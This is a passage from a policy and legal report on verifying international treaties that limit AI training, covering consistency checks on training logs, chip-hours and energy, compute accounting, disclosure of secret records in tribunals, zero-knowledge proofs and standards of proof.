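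A large mismatch suggests that the log, the checkpoint and the data do not all come from the same run. Small mismatches usually have ordinary causes, such as chips that round differently, programs that log an average over several steps, or programs that add a penalty term to the loss they report. These causes affect the whole log, whereas a join between two runs appears at one step. Choi and colleagues also look for outliers in a model's loss on text it never trained on. The operator will find it hard to prepare for this test if the expert chooses the text.

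The same kind of measurement can limit how much of the declared data the operator could have skipped. Choi and colleagues measure how much better the model remembers each declared passage at one checkpoint than at the one before. They do the same for unseen passages and find, for example, the value below which a tenth of the unseen passages fall. If $f$ is the share of declared passages that also fall below that value, the skipped share $\kappa$ should be no more than about

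$$\kappa \leq \frac{f}{0.1}$$

So if 2 per cent of the declared passages fall below it, the operator skipped at most about 20 per cent of them.

The total time taken by the steps in the training log can be compared with the time the scheduler recorded for the job. If R-12 took 864,000 steps averaging 5.4 seconds, the steps fill 54 of the 60 scheduled days and leave six for crashes, loading and maintenance. A total of more than 60 days is impossible, and a total of exactly 60 suggests that someone worked out the step times from the dates. If the steps fill only 30 days, the chips may have spent the rest on another job.

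The innocent explanation for missing time is that the run kept failing, and the time lost to failures varies greatly between honestly reported runs. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports that Meta lost 56 per cent of total time to failures when it trained OPT, an early large model. By contrast, *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's ByteRobust system kept 9,600 chips training effectively for 97 per cent of a three-month period.

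Slow steps are similarly ambiguous, because either a hidden job on the same machines or ordinary congestion would slow the declared job. *TrainMover* (2024) cites measurements in which background tasks and network trouble slowed training by about 35 per cent on average.

Restarts should mostly line up with hardware faults. If the fault log shows a chip failing in a server, but the training log shows that server still working at full speed, someone may have invented that part of the training log, unless a spare server took over at once. A restart with no recorded fault might mean that the operator cleared the chips for another job, but it might also have an ordinary cause. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. About 30 per cent of them had no confirmed or suspected hardware cause and came from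 software bugs, planned maintenance and the like. ByteRobust recorded 5,948 failures that gave no explicit fault signal, alongside 38,236 that did.

At Meta's rate, R-12 would have had about 320 interruptions, but its scheduler shows only 40 jobs. This is not necessarily suspicious, because software that restarts runs automatically can do so within the same job. Meta's software handled nearly all restarts this way and needed significant manual work only three times. When engineers trained the Salamandra language models, however, someone had to submit a new job after every interruption, and it sometimes waited in a queue for free machines (*Salamandra Technical Report*, 2025). An expert therefore needs to know how the centre restarts its runs before drawing conclusions from the number of jobs. The gaps between jobs deserve more attention, because if another user ran a job on the same chips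 during a gap, the scheduler should show that too.

Saving a checkpoint leaves a trace in the storage system. Meta's storage system could sustain writes of two terabytes a second, so on a system that fast, one of R-12's 5.67-terabyte checkpoints would appear as a burst of about three seconds. The power draw may dip at the same moment, because the chips can pause while they save. If the storage log shows no burst on 2 April, when the operator says it saved the checkpoint, but a large one on 11 May, the night before the inspection, someone may have copied the file in from elsewhere. But some programs write checkpoints slowly in the background, and many storage logs keep only hourly totals, which would hide a three-second burst.

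### Llama 3.1 405B

An expert can also compare the claimed computation with the chip-hours and the energy. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good example because Meta published unusually full figures and nobody suspects it of hiding a run. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The model has 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

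$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

This matches the total in Meta's paper. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that carries Meta's figures for the model family, gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model. Averaged over those hours, the operations come to 342 trillion a second per chip, or 35 per cent of the H100 chip's peak of 989 trillion. But according to Meta's paper, the chips ran at 38 to 43 per cent of peak. At 400 trillion operations a second, the speed it gives for one of its main settings, the run would have needed only 26.4 million chip-hours, which leaves about 4.5 million unexplained.

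One explanation is that the counting rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the others in the same text. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9 per cent more than the rule gives. The other explanation is lost time, since Meta says only that its chips did useful training for more than 90 per cent of the run.

| Calculation | Operations per second per chip | Share of peak |
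|---|---|---|
| Six operations per weight and token, over all 30.84 million chip-hours | 342 trillion | 35% |
| With attention counted as NVIDIA counts it | 372 trillion | 38% |
| With attention, if the chips trained for 90% of those hours | 414 trillion | 42% |
| Speeds in Meta's paper | 380–430 trillion | 38–43% |

Ordinary causes are therefore enough to explain the gap. Meta's late training on very long texts, which requires much more attention computation, would add more operations, and the chip-hours may also include the fine-tuning that followed the main run.

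A dishonest operator could use the same explanations. Suppose a verifier assumed that the chips could have run at 43 per cent of peak throughout, with no time lost and no attention computation to count. The declared work would then have needed 24.8 million chip-hours, leaving 6 million, or about a fifth of the total, unexplained. Meta's 70B model took 7 million chip-hours, so from these figures alone the verifier could not rule out a second run nearly that large.

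The smaller Llama models leave even more room. If each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the size Meta gives for its training corpus, the same division gives 25 per cent of peak for the 70B model and 14 per cent for the 8B model. One developer's honest figures for three related models therefore differ by a factor of about 2.5.

The energy figure of about 21.6 gigawatt-hours assumes that each chip drew 700 watts, which is its maximum rating, not a meter reading. At an average of 560 watts, the chips would have used 17.3 gigawatt-hours. The published carbon emissions come to between 288 and 291 tonnes per million chip-hours for all three models, so they were almost certainly calculated from the chip-hours. If so, they cannot show which energy figure is closer or confirm the chip-hours.

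Meta's table of interruptions is useful, but it covers only 54 days. On 16,384 chips, that is at most 21.2 million chip-hours, or 69 per cent of the total. The table also lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1 per cent of 419, when the correct share is 35.3 per cent. The counts add up to 419, so the mistake is probably in the percentage. A hostile expert could make a similar error in an accused state's records look suspicious.

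### Newer models are harder to check

The six-operation rule needs more care with recent models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open model from the developer Reflection that has 501.3 billion weights but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token. An expert who put the full number into the formula would overstate the computation by a factor of about 21. Reflection also spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500 chips, or roughly 7 million chip-hours. Part of that computation went into generating the model's own attempts, so the total can't be estimated from the number of tokens in the original training data.

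Beam's chips ran at 21 per cent of peak in steady training, or 18 per cent once the report's calculation includes the warm-up after restarts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, measured 56 per cent on a much smaller cluster of 128 H100s. The chips and models differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap shows why a verifier cannot pick one normal speed and accuse everyone who falls below it. If the verifier had held Meta to 56 per cent, nearly 12 million of the 405B model's chip-hours would have looked unexplained.

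Even very open projects publish figures that do not fully agree. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model with 70 billion weights and reports about 6 million chip-hours for its main run, noting that this excludes failures, downtime and other overheads. It then estimates that the run could realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, which is 8.8 million chip-hours. Its energy figure of 5 gigawatt-hours, which assumes 560 watts per chip, matches the 90-day estimate rather than the 6 million chip-hours. A reader who missed the note about exclusions might think that 2.8 million chip-hours were unaccounted for.

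The gap is larger in the successor's report. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists about 2 million chip-hours logged and about 9 million allocated, and its table of logs omits some phases. An allocation is only permission to use the chips, so some hours may have gone unused, and research projects use many hours on experiments that nobody writes up. But if a state suspected of a secret run gave that explanation, a tribunal would need to see the records of those experiments before accepting it.

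Public reporting standards would not solve this. The criteria in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, require hardware hours to only one significant figure, so Meta could meet them by reporting 30 million chip-hours for anything from 25 to 35 million. A verifier with the operator's internal records could use the measured speed of each stage and the exact length of each stoppage. For a well-documented run, this might reduce the margin from a fifth to a few per cent, though the verifier would then depend more heavily on records that the operator wrote.

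### Chips that ran something else

Agreement among the records of one run is not evidence that the operator carried out no other runs. If a state trained a permitted model and a forbidden one on R-12's cluster and handed over only the permitted model's files, every loss in those files would still match its checkpoint, and every restart would still match its fault.

To look for the other run, the verifier has to start from the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips do, the verifier tests the entries, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

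R-12's cluster of 10,000 chips can supply 14.4 million chip-hours in 60 days. In an invented register, the declared training run took 7.2 million, answering users took 4.3 million, and maintenance and idle time took 1.7 million. That leaves 1.2 million chip-hours unaccounted for, equal to five days on the whole cluster. Whether this remainder matters depends on the treaty's rule. If the treaty limits large runs to 30 days, the remainder could not hide a second run of that length on the whole cluster, but it could hide days 31 to 35 of the declared run. If the treaty bans some runs because of their training data, the remainder could easily hold a small banned run.

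The verifier cannot simply accept the operator's figure for each job, because the operator could list a small job as a large one and use the spare hours for something else. Baker and colleagues propose three ways to work out how many hours a job deserves. One way assumes that the operator used its chips efficiently:

$$H = \frac{C}{P \times u}$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations in the declared job, which the verifier has checked separately, $P$ is the chip's peak number of operations per hour, and $u$ is the highest share of that peak the operator could plausibly have reached. This calculation left Meta with 6 million unexplained chip-hours. A high $u$ makes it harder to hide work but causes more false alarms about operators whose software is merely slow. Baker and colleagues suggest using a speed that operators achieve in practice, and even helping slow operators reach it, perhaps with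 compensation for the efficiency gains this gives away.

A second way estimates from outside measurements how many operations the chips performed, and limits how many the operator may claim for each necessary operation. The two counts differ because chips often repeat a calculation during training when that is quicker than storing the first result. The tests on the A100 showed that power readings alone leave a wide range for the number of operations performed. The third way counts only the hours in which the power draw or data traffic looks as expected for the declared job. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might fit a job into fewer hours while keeping its usual pattern, and recommend research on whether this is possible.

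An operator with hours to hide would also want its declared jobs to look bigger than they were. It could declare the same job twice, or submit code full of calculations that have no effect and that it never ran. The verifier can search for near-duplicates and limit how many it accepts. Baker and colleagues think the useless calculations would be the hardest of these tricks to counter, because someone has to work out which parts of the code do nothing.

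The verifier may not need to examine every hour so closely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests putting chips in groups, such as 128 per group, with fast links inside each group but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the gradients that chips exchange when many of them train one model. A verifier could then treat these groups as unable to join a large run. This would work much less well for verifying a ban on small dangerous runs, since 128 chips can train a useful model by themselves.

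Some hours will remain unexplained under any of these methods. Baker and colleagues recommend that the verifier first ask the operator to explain them, then investigate the weeks or buildings involved through more inspections, reruns and interviews. If that fails, the verifier could ask for more intrusive access or, in an extreme case, demand that the operator switch off some of its clusters during the investigation. Similarly, when the International Atomic Energy Agency's records of nuclear material do not add up, it often has the facility's whole physical inventory taken again, which is slow and expensive.

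### What a forger has left to spend

Compute accounting also makes a false transcript harder to produce. Choi and colleagues had to assume that a forger might use any feasible amount of computing power. Baker and colleagues point out that detecting a forgery becomes easier if the verifier knows that the operator's chips did no large undeclared work and that no declared job was secretly used to make the forgery. The forger could then use at most as much computation as the declared run would have taken.

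Suppose R-12's operator spent nearly all of its 14.4 million chip-hours on a forbidden model and wants to present a false transcript of a permitted run of the same size. The false run must account for the hours in the register that the forbidden model used, so any computation used to make the forgery must fit into the hours that remain unexplained. If the verifier can account for only four-fifths of the total, 2.9 million chip-hours remain. That is too few for a forgery that took as much computation as honest training, but enough for one that took a tenth as much.

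This protection covers only the clusters that the verifier knows about, and only while the accounting is under way. An operator could still make the forgery a year later on other chips unless it had already sealed its checkpoints. The argument can also become circular. The verifier trusts the register because reruns support the declared jobs, and trusts the reruns partly because the register limits how much compute a forger could use. Baker and colleagues do not say how closely the register must account for compute for this reasoning to hold. The answer depends on how little compute someone would need to forge a transcript for a very large model, which nobody has established.

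### Six layers

A verifier needs to do more than account for known chips. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four claims: the declared jobs happened as the operator described, those jobs obeyed the rules, the declared clusters did nothing else on a large scale, and no large undeclared clusters exist. A cheating state needs to defeat the check on only one claim and will presumably choose the weakest check, so even excellent reruns of declared jobs are of little use if nobody is looking for undeclared clusters.

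They then describe six layers of verification. Each layer is a group of similar methods that together test all four claims, so any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it could expose an omitted run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | The chips sign a certificate for each job, and some certificates are missing | Current chips are probably hackable, and replacing them would be very expensive |
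| Network taps | Data moving between machines does not fit any declared job | The best taps need redesigned hardware, and nobody has solved how to analyse all the data |
| Sensors for power and similar signals | Chips were busy when the operator declared no job | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | An engineer or technician reports the run | A small or loyal team may keep quiet |
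| Interviews with staff | Employees give conflicting accounts of what the chips were doing | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Informants or intercepted messages reveal it | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The human layers are particularly relevant to missing records, because an engineer remembers a run even after someone deletes its files. Baker and colleagues propose that an operator regularly send its relevant employees to a building that the verifier controls. If every visit lasts the same time, the employer cannot tell who reported something. The verifier could show each employee there the declarations about their own work. A technician who knew nothing about a forbidden run might still notice that a cluster declared idle in July had been fully in use.

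These programmes could start with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the layers that rely on chips and devices until research advances substantially. They are also unsure how well the human layers would work against a government that divided the work among small groups and chose people for their loyalty. The layers are most valuable in combination, because a state would have to cheat in quite different ways to keep an engineer silent and to falsify a sensor.

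### Does agreement among one operator's records count?

Suppose that R-12's losses match its checkpoints, its steps fit the schedule, and its chip-hours fit the electricity used. The operator's lawyers might present these as three independent confirmations. The International Court of Justice would have reason to be cautious, since in *Armed Activities* it distrusted evidence that came from a single source.

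An expert should first find out which numbers were measured and which were calculated from others. The Llama emissions appear to have been calculated from the chip-hours. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another language model, obtains its total operations by multiplying chip-hours by an average speed, so dividing the total by the chip-hours would only return that speed and confirm nothing. Matching figures also confirm nothing when one source has copied the other. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* repeats Meta's mistaken figure of 30.1 per cent for GPU failures, so the error now appears in two publications.

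Even separately measured records give limited support if one party could have changed them all. Their agreement supports an operator's account only to the extent that forged records would probably have contradicted each other. A hurried administrator, such as the one in Moscow, would probably have left contradictions, but a government with months to prepare could write a script that generated the log, scheduler entries and telemetry together, including plausible crashes.

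The match between checkpoints and losses is harder to fake than the others. A forger cannot invent 8,640 sets of working weights with a script, because producing weights that give the right losses on the declared data takes real computation. The match is therefore good evidence that the log and checkpoints belong together, although both could come from the spring run rather than the summer one.

To date the records, the tribunal needs evidence the operator could not arrange, and the weather might occasionally provide it. Meta noticed that its training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day because higher midday temperatures affected the speed of the chips. If R-12's cluster behaved similarly, an expert could compare the daily pattern in its step times with a foreign weather service's records for that summer. A log from a cool spring might not match. However, the effect is small, and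 a forger could use the same weather records to add it to an invented log.

Records of broken hardware could be more useful. Faulty GPUs interrupted Meta's training 148 times in 54 days, and an operator that buys its chips abroad may return some of the broken ones to the manufacturer. The foreign manufacturer would then have the return dates and serial numbers, which an expert could compare with the operator's fault log. A cluster that was supposedly idle from day 31 should have had fewer chip failures after that, although the returns would not prove what the cluster was training.

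R-12's own records should therefore count as one source when they agree, with extra weight for the checkpoints because they would be harder to forge.

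## Can secret training records be tested fairly?

Most of these checks require someone outside the operator's control to read its files, and an operator has good reasons to refuse. A rival that obtained R-12's final checkpoint would have the model itself without paying for the training. The settings and data order would help the rival train its own models, and the scheduler's database would reveal how a government uses its computing power. But the other side can look for mistakes in the records only if it can read them, just as Bahrain's experts had to read Qatar's letters to expose their flaws.

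### The ByLock data

The closest precedent is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), in which a teacher at a Turkish state school challenged a conviction that rested on server data he had never been able to examine. After part of the army attempted a coup in July 2016, the Turkish authorities blamed a network linked to Fetullah Gülen, a Turkish citizen living in the United States, and treated it as a terrorist organization. Police arrested Yalçınkaya that September. The main evidence against him was his alleged use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that Turkish courts believed only members of the organization used. He denied ever using it.

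Türkiye's intelligence agency, the MİT, had accessed ByLock's main server, in Lithuania, in early 2016. It began sharing the data with the police and other institutions in May but did not give prosecutors the raw data until December. By then, police had used the data to arrest people, including Yalçınkaya. To identify users, the authorities searched Turkish internet companies' traffic records for subscribers who had connected to the server. The agency's March 2017 list contained 129,862 users. Nine months later, the authorities removed 11,480 people from the user list because a trap application had connected them to the server without their knowledge.

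The government told the court that the data were sound. The server's database software had created the file automatically, and the agency had computed a hash before handing it over. Two experts had then copied the file in front of a judge and a camera, and one copy had gone into a safe. The court observed that the steps taken after the handover protected the data only from that day. Those steps did not show whether anyone had changed the data earlier, which was Yalçınkaya's concern. The custody record for R-12's checkpoint also does not show whether anyone changed the checkpoint before the handover.

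The government also pointed out that the agency and the police had separately extracted the same results. This is weak evidence because both worked from the same file.

The court found the trial unfair because of how the Turkish courts had handled Yalçınkaya's requests and objections.

| What Yalçınkaya wanted | What the Turkish courts did | Counterpart in a dispute over R-12 |
|---|---|---|
| The raw server data | They did not answer the request | The scheduler's database itself, not a summary of it |
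| An independent examination of the raw data | They did not answer this request either | A rerun, or a search of the disks, by an outside expert |
| An explanation of how the agency had protected the data before December 2016, and of why its user lists differed | They did not address these points | An account of who could change the files before the inspectors came |
| His own decrypted messages and contacts | The appeal court asked the police for them, then gave judgment before they arrived | The particular entries that are said to prove the breach |
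| Proof that only members of the organization used ByLock | They largely adopted the agency's findings | Reasons for treating 40 jobs as one run |

The court accepted that there might have been good reasons to withhold the raw data, which contained information about more than 100,000 other people. But the Turkish courts had never given those reasons, so Yalçınkaya could not challenge them. Under the court's case law, a state may withhold evidence from the defence only when this is strictly necessary, and the procedure must make up for the disadvantage. If the defence cannot examine the evidence itself, the judges must give it "the most searching scrutiny".

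The court did not decide whether the data were intact. It said it could not assess the precautions, partly because no Turkish court had done so. It also had too little reason to doubt that Yalçınkaya had used ByLock, because the internet companies' records matched the server data about him. It left open whether the agency had obtained the data lawfully and whether he should have received the raw file. A trial can therefore be unfair even if the central record is accurate, and a tribunal could make the same mistake if it relied on R-12's scheduler database without letting the other side test it.

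The ruling did not lead to a quick remedy. According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, a Turkish court convicted Yalçınkaya again in September 2024, subject to appeal. The Council of Europe's *H46-41 Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2025) records a request that Türkiye complete the reopened case in line with European standards and consider ways to spare the European Court of Human Rights from repeating the same finding. The court's notice *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023) counted about 8,500 similar applications. Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025) reports that the court found that 239 more people had unfair trials. Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026) reports three further rulings, covering 947 applicants. If a court found years after a dispute over AI training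 that one side had been denied access to records, the operator might already have deleted the checkpoints. A treaty on AI training should therefore settle who may examine which records before any dispute begins.

### From one defendant to two states

The right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights would protect R-12's engineers if a European country prosecuted them. A government accused of breaking a treaty could not claim that right. In a case between states, fairness depends on the broader principle that a court must treat the parties equally and let each answer the other's evidence.

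The accused state usually holds the training records, as it would in a dispute over R-12, whereas in Yalçınkaya's trial the accuser held the data. The accuser would therefore need access, and the accused could use secrecy to protect itself. A criminal court can order the prosecution to disclose a file. The International Court of Justice can call on a state to produce a document under Article 49 of its Statute, but if the state refuses, the court can only take formal note of the refusal. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about mines that damaged British warships off Albania, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy. The court declined to draw any conclusion from this beyond what the events themselves showed, a precedent that might encourage a state to withhold incriminating records.

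An accused state would be in nearly the same position as Yalçınkaya if a rival's intelligence service hacked R-12's cluster, spent months processing the data, and gave the tribunal only its own analysis. Unlike Yalçınkaya, the state would still have its original files to compare with the analysis. But it could not show how the rival had altered or selected the data without seeing what the rival had copied, and the rival would probably resist disclosure to protect its source.

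Access to training records does little for a party that cannot analyse them. At the International Criminal Court, lawyers discuss this as a problem of equality of arms, which means that each side must have a fair chance to present its case. *Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court* (de Arcos Tejerizo, 2023) argues that the expertise digital evidence demands may widen the gap between the prosecution and the defence. It also cites a 1999 ruling in which appeals judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal said that equality of arms needs to be read more generously in international courts than in domestic ones, partly because an international tribunal depends on states to provide evidence.

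International judges have enforced disclosure firmly when they had control over the party holding the information. In July 2010, the judges trying the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga halted the trial after prosecutors disobeyed an order to disclose an intermediary's identity. A tribunal hearing a case between states could suspend its proceedings too, but this would help an accused state that wanted delay.

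The gap in resources between states could be even wider than the gap between a prosecutor and a defendant. Many governments do not have enough suitable chips to rerun a useful sample of R-12. RUSADA complained that nine months was too little time with the Moscow data. A treaty could reduce the inequality by giving the tribunal a budget for computing and experts that whichever side needed it could use.

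### Letting a few experts look

The parties could agree to let a few experts from each side see the secret records. The experts would promise confidentiality and work in a guarded room on computers with no network connection. They would write a full report for the tribunal and a version without the secrets for everyone else. World Trade Organization panels used comparable rules in the disputes over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, letting approved people read the most sensitive business information on isolated computers.

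This would work well for the scheduler's database. An accuser's expert could look for missing job numbers and suspicious gaps without learning how to build the model. It is riskier for the weights and settings. An expert cannot memorize 810 gigabytes, but can memorize a learning rate or an unusual training method, and may return to a government that wants that information. The accuser could choose experts from neutral countries, but the operator still could not make them forget what they had seen.

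Judges would have to trust these experts to keep the secrets. They would also have to trust that the hearing was fair even though the accuser's government, and perhaps most of its lawyers, had seen only the shortened report. If the two sides' experts disagreed about a secret file, the judges would have to examine it themselves or find someone else who could.

Alternatively, the tribunal could appoint its own experts and send them to the data centre. Article 50 of the International Court of Justice's Statute allows the court to entrust any person or organization with an inquiry or an expert opinion. In *Corfu Channel*, the court sent naval experts to the Albanian coast to help determine whether lookouts there would have noticed ships laying mines. For R-12, the experts could choose the stretches, rerun them on site, and take away only the errors they measured. Under the court's rules, both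 states would receive the report and have a chance to comment on it.

A fair test would depend heavily on the experts' instructions. In Yalçınkaya's case, the appeal court's independent expert examined only the reports and records already in the file, not the raw server data. Other outside specialists, who reviewed ByLock for the authorities in 2020, worked from public sources and the authorities' own reports. A tribunal's order should therefore name the original files and disks that the expert must examine and let both parties suggest tests.

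With appointed experts, everyone has to trust a few people whose work neither side can fully repeat. If a court had appointed only one of Qatar's two pairs of document examiners, the judges might never have learned how uncertain the result was. For R-12, two appointed teams could test the same sealed checkpoints separately. This would cost more and expose the secrets to more people, but it would show the judges whether the answer depended on who did the test.

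### Proving a total without revealing it

One party (the prover) could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the other side (the verifier) that a statement about its records is true, without showing the records to anyone. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes three properties that these proofs normally need: an honest prover always succeeds, a dishonest one cannot realistically prove a false statement, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

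Suppose the treaty limits a run to 30 days on 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator says R-12's 40 jobs stayed under this limit, but it wants to keep the size of every job secret. When each job ended, the operator sealed the job's chip-hours in a kind of commitment that anyone can add to the others without opening any of them.

The verifier adds the 40 commitments together and gets a sealed total, $T$. Subtracting this from the limit gives another sealed number, the unused allowance. The operator now has to prove that the allowance is not negative. It writes the allowance in binary and seals each digit separately:

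$$7{,}200{,}000 - T = \sum_{i=0}^{22} 2^i b_i, \qquad b_i \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $b_i$ is one binary digit. The verifier combines the sealed digits and checks that the result matches the sealed allowance. For each digit, it also sends the operator a random challenge. The operator can reliably answer only if the digit is 0 or 1, and the answer does not reveal which.

If the jobs used 7 million chip-hours, the allowance is 200,000, which the operator can write in binary. If they used 14.4 million, the allowance is minus 7.2 million, and no set of zeros and ones in the formula can produce a negative number. The operator must also prove that no single job has negative hours, because a negative entry could cancel out a large one. The verifier then learns that the sealed total is within the limit without learning the total.

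The proof would work equally well if the operator had sealed false chip-hours. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that proofs of this kind can guarantee that a program produced a given output from a given input. Cryptography can also help confirm where the input came from, but not that the source was right. The tribunal would still need a meter reading or a cloud company's invoice to test the chip-hours.

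### From one sum to a whole training run

The operator could instead prove that training on the sealed data turned the sealed starting weights into the sealed final weights. This is a much stronger claim, because invented weights would not satisfy it. Proving it also takes far more computation, since the proof has to cover the chips' calculations at every step.

By 2026, researchers had proved small parts of this process. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), Akgül, Borg and colleagues trained small add-ons to existing language models. Each step took between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds to prove, and they combined the proofs of the steps into a final proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes that a verifier could check in under 200 milliseconds. The proof could also show that training had stayed within a quota on data from particular sources. This could help enforce a ban on certain training data,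 if the operator had labelled the data honestly.

The quick check would be very useful to a tribunal because both states and the judges could run it themselves on ordinary computers. This would put a poorer state at much less of a disadvantage than a rerun would.

Training is harder to prove for larger models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (June 2026), reviewed the existing systems and found none that had handled a model with more than about 13 billion weights. At that size, proving a single step of training a small add-on took about 250 seconds. At the same speed, proving 864,000 steps would take one chip about 2,500 days. Many chips could share the work, but R-12 has 31 times as many weights and trains all of them. Baker and colleagues had earlier estimated that proving training takes about 500,000 times as much computation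 as the training itself.

Existing systems also use exact arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could avoid most of the cost. The operator would seal intermediate results throughout the run, and the verifier would later pick some steps to challenge. The operator would rerun those steps on its usual chips, then prove that a random sample of the operations was correct and matched the sealed results. The proof would use the same rounding as the chips and keep the model's design secret. They estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, mostly because the chips would have to repeat their calculations exactly.

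Nobody has measured that figure on a complete system. They expect a usable prototype to take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029, and list 13 problems that researchers still have to solve. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only part of their weights for each token. Beam, Reflection's open model, would be outside its scope for both reasons.

The design also depends on network taps or similar equipment that the operator does not control. Otherwise, the operator could seal results for a computation that never took place.

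A valid proof can also mislead people about what it covers. Luck and colleagues examined nine published methods for certifying properties such as a model's accuracy or fairness while keeping the model secret, and found at least six partly vulnerable. Many of the methods certified a model's behaviour only on one set of test data, so a model could pass and then behave very differently on new data, even though the cryptography itself was not broken. They recommend testing on fresh data that is independent of the model. If a treaty banned models that could write attack code, a proof that R-12 had failed one known test of that ability would not be enough to show that R-12 complied.

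Judges who relied on a zero-knowledge proof would have to trust the mathematics, the checking program, and the source of the sealed records. They could reduce the risk from the checking program by having each state write its own. It would be harder to decide whether the formal statement in the proof meant the same as the treaty. For example, "chip-hours in the 40 listed jobs" is precise enough to prove, but it leaves out any job the operator did not list.

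A proof can settle a narrow question well, such as whether a total exceeds a limit, but it is a poor substitute for letting an expert search the records. The European court held that disclosure covers potentially relevant material even if the prosecution never examined it, because the defence may notice something that nobody else thought to look for. WADA's experts searched the Moscow laboratory's disks and found that the administrator had set a clock to 1 August. Nobody would have thought to ask for a proof that this had never happened.

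## How sure must a tribunal be, and what do technical error rates prove?

Even if both sides could examine R-12's records fairly, some doubt would remain. A rerun can fail because of a faulty chip, a power meter can raise a false alarm, and some files will be missing. The standard of proof determines how much doubt the judges may tolerate, and the burden of proof determines which side loses if too much remains. The Statute of the International Court of Justice sets no standard of proof. The court has worked one out case by case and has never expressed it as a percentage.

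### From *Corfu Channel* to *Bosnia v. Serbia*

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain argued in *Corfu Channel* that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, described seeing mines loaded onto two ships. In 1949 the court rejected this charge because an accusation so grave needed "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

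Britain also argued that Albania must at least have known about the minefield and should have warned shipping. Britain had no direct proof, since the evidence was in territory Albania controlled. The court held that a state in this position may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely, and the court's naval experts concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The court found this enough to hold Albania responsible, but added that control of the coast did not by itself prove knowledge or shift the burden of proof to Albania.

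A government's data centre is at least as closed to outsiders as Albania's coast was. An accuser could therefore try to prove a forbidden run from chip purchases, electricity readings and staff movements, without any files from the cluster. But these facts would have to support only one conclusion, and activity at a busy data centre usually has several possible explanations.

In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), about the war of 1992 to 1995, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia had committed genocide and that it was legally responsible for the killers' acts. It required a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation, for the claims that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide. The court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, but held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish it.

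An accusation that a state secretly trained a model to attack other countries' power grids would probably need fully conclusive evidence. A complaint that it handed over its job records a month late should need much less. The cases give little guidance on anything in between, such as a run that exceeded a 30-day limit by a week. States could set the standard of proof in the treaty. The anti-doping rules set one for disputes over whether a national agency had met its obligations, so in the Moscow case WADA had to show only that a breach was more likely than not.

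### Why a graver charge needs stronger proof

The usual justification is the harm that a wrong finding does. A state wrongly found to have trained a forbidden weapon could face sanctions, and its rivals might abandon the treaty in response. If $C_w$ is the cost of a wrong finding and $C_m$ the cost of missing a real breach, a tribunal that wanted to keep the expected harm low would find a breach only when its probability exceeded

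$$p^{*} = \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_m}$$

The threshold is 50 per cent when the two mistakes are equally bad, and 95 per cent when a wrong finding is 19 times as bad as the other mistake.

The formula also reveals a weakness in the argument. A graver charge increases the harm of a wrong finding, but it also increases the harm of missing a violation, because missing a dangerous run is worse than missing a minor one. If both harms rise in proportion, the threshold stays the same. The court's approach makes more sense for a judgment that comes years after the event, when it is too late to prevent much harm but a wrong finding can still cause a lot of it. An inspectorate deciding whether to ask for another visit can reasonably act on far weaker evidence than a court would need, because a mistake wastes only a few days of people's time.

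A second justification is that grave breaches are rarer than minor ones, so it takes more evidence to make one probable. The English judge Lord Nicholls made this point in 1996 in a case about alleged child abuse. Rarity is a sensible reason to start from a low probability, but it does not justify a higher threshold, because a judge who did both would count the rarity twice.

### *The Gambia v. Myanmar*

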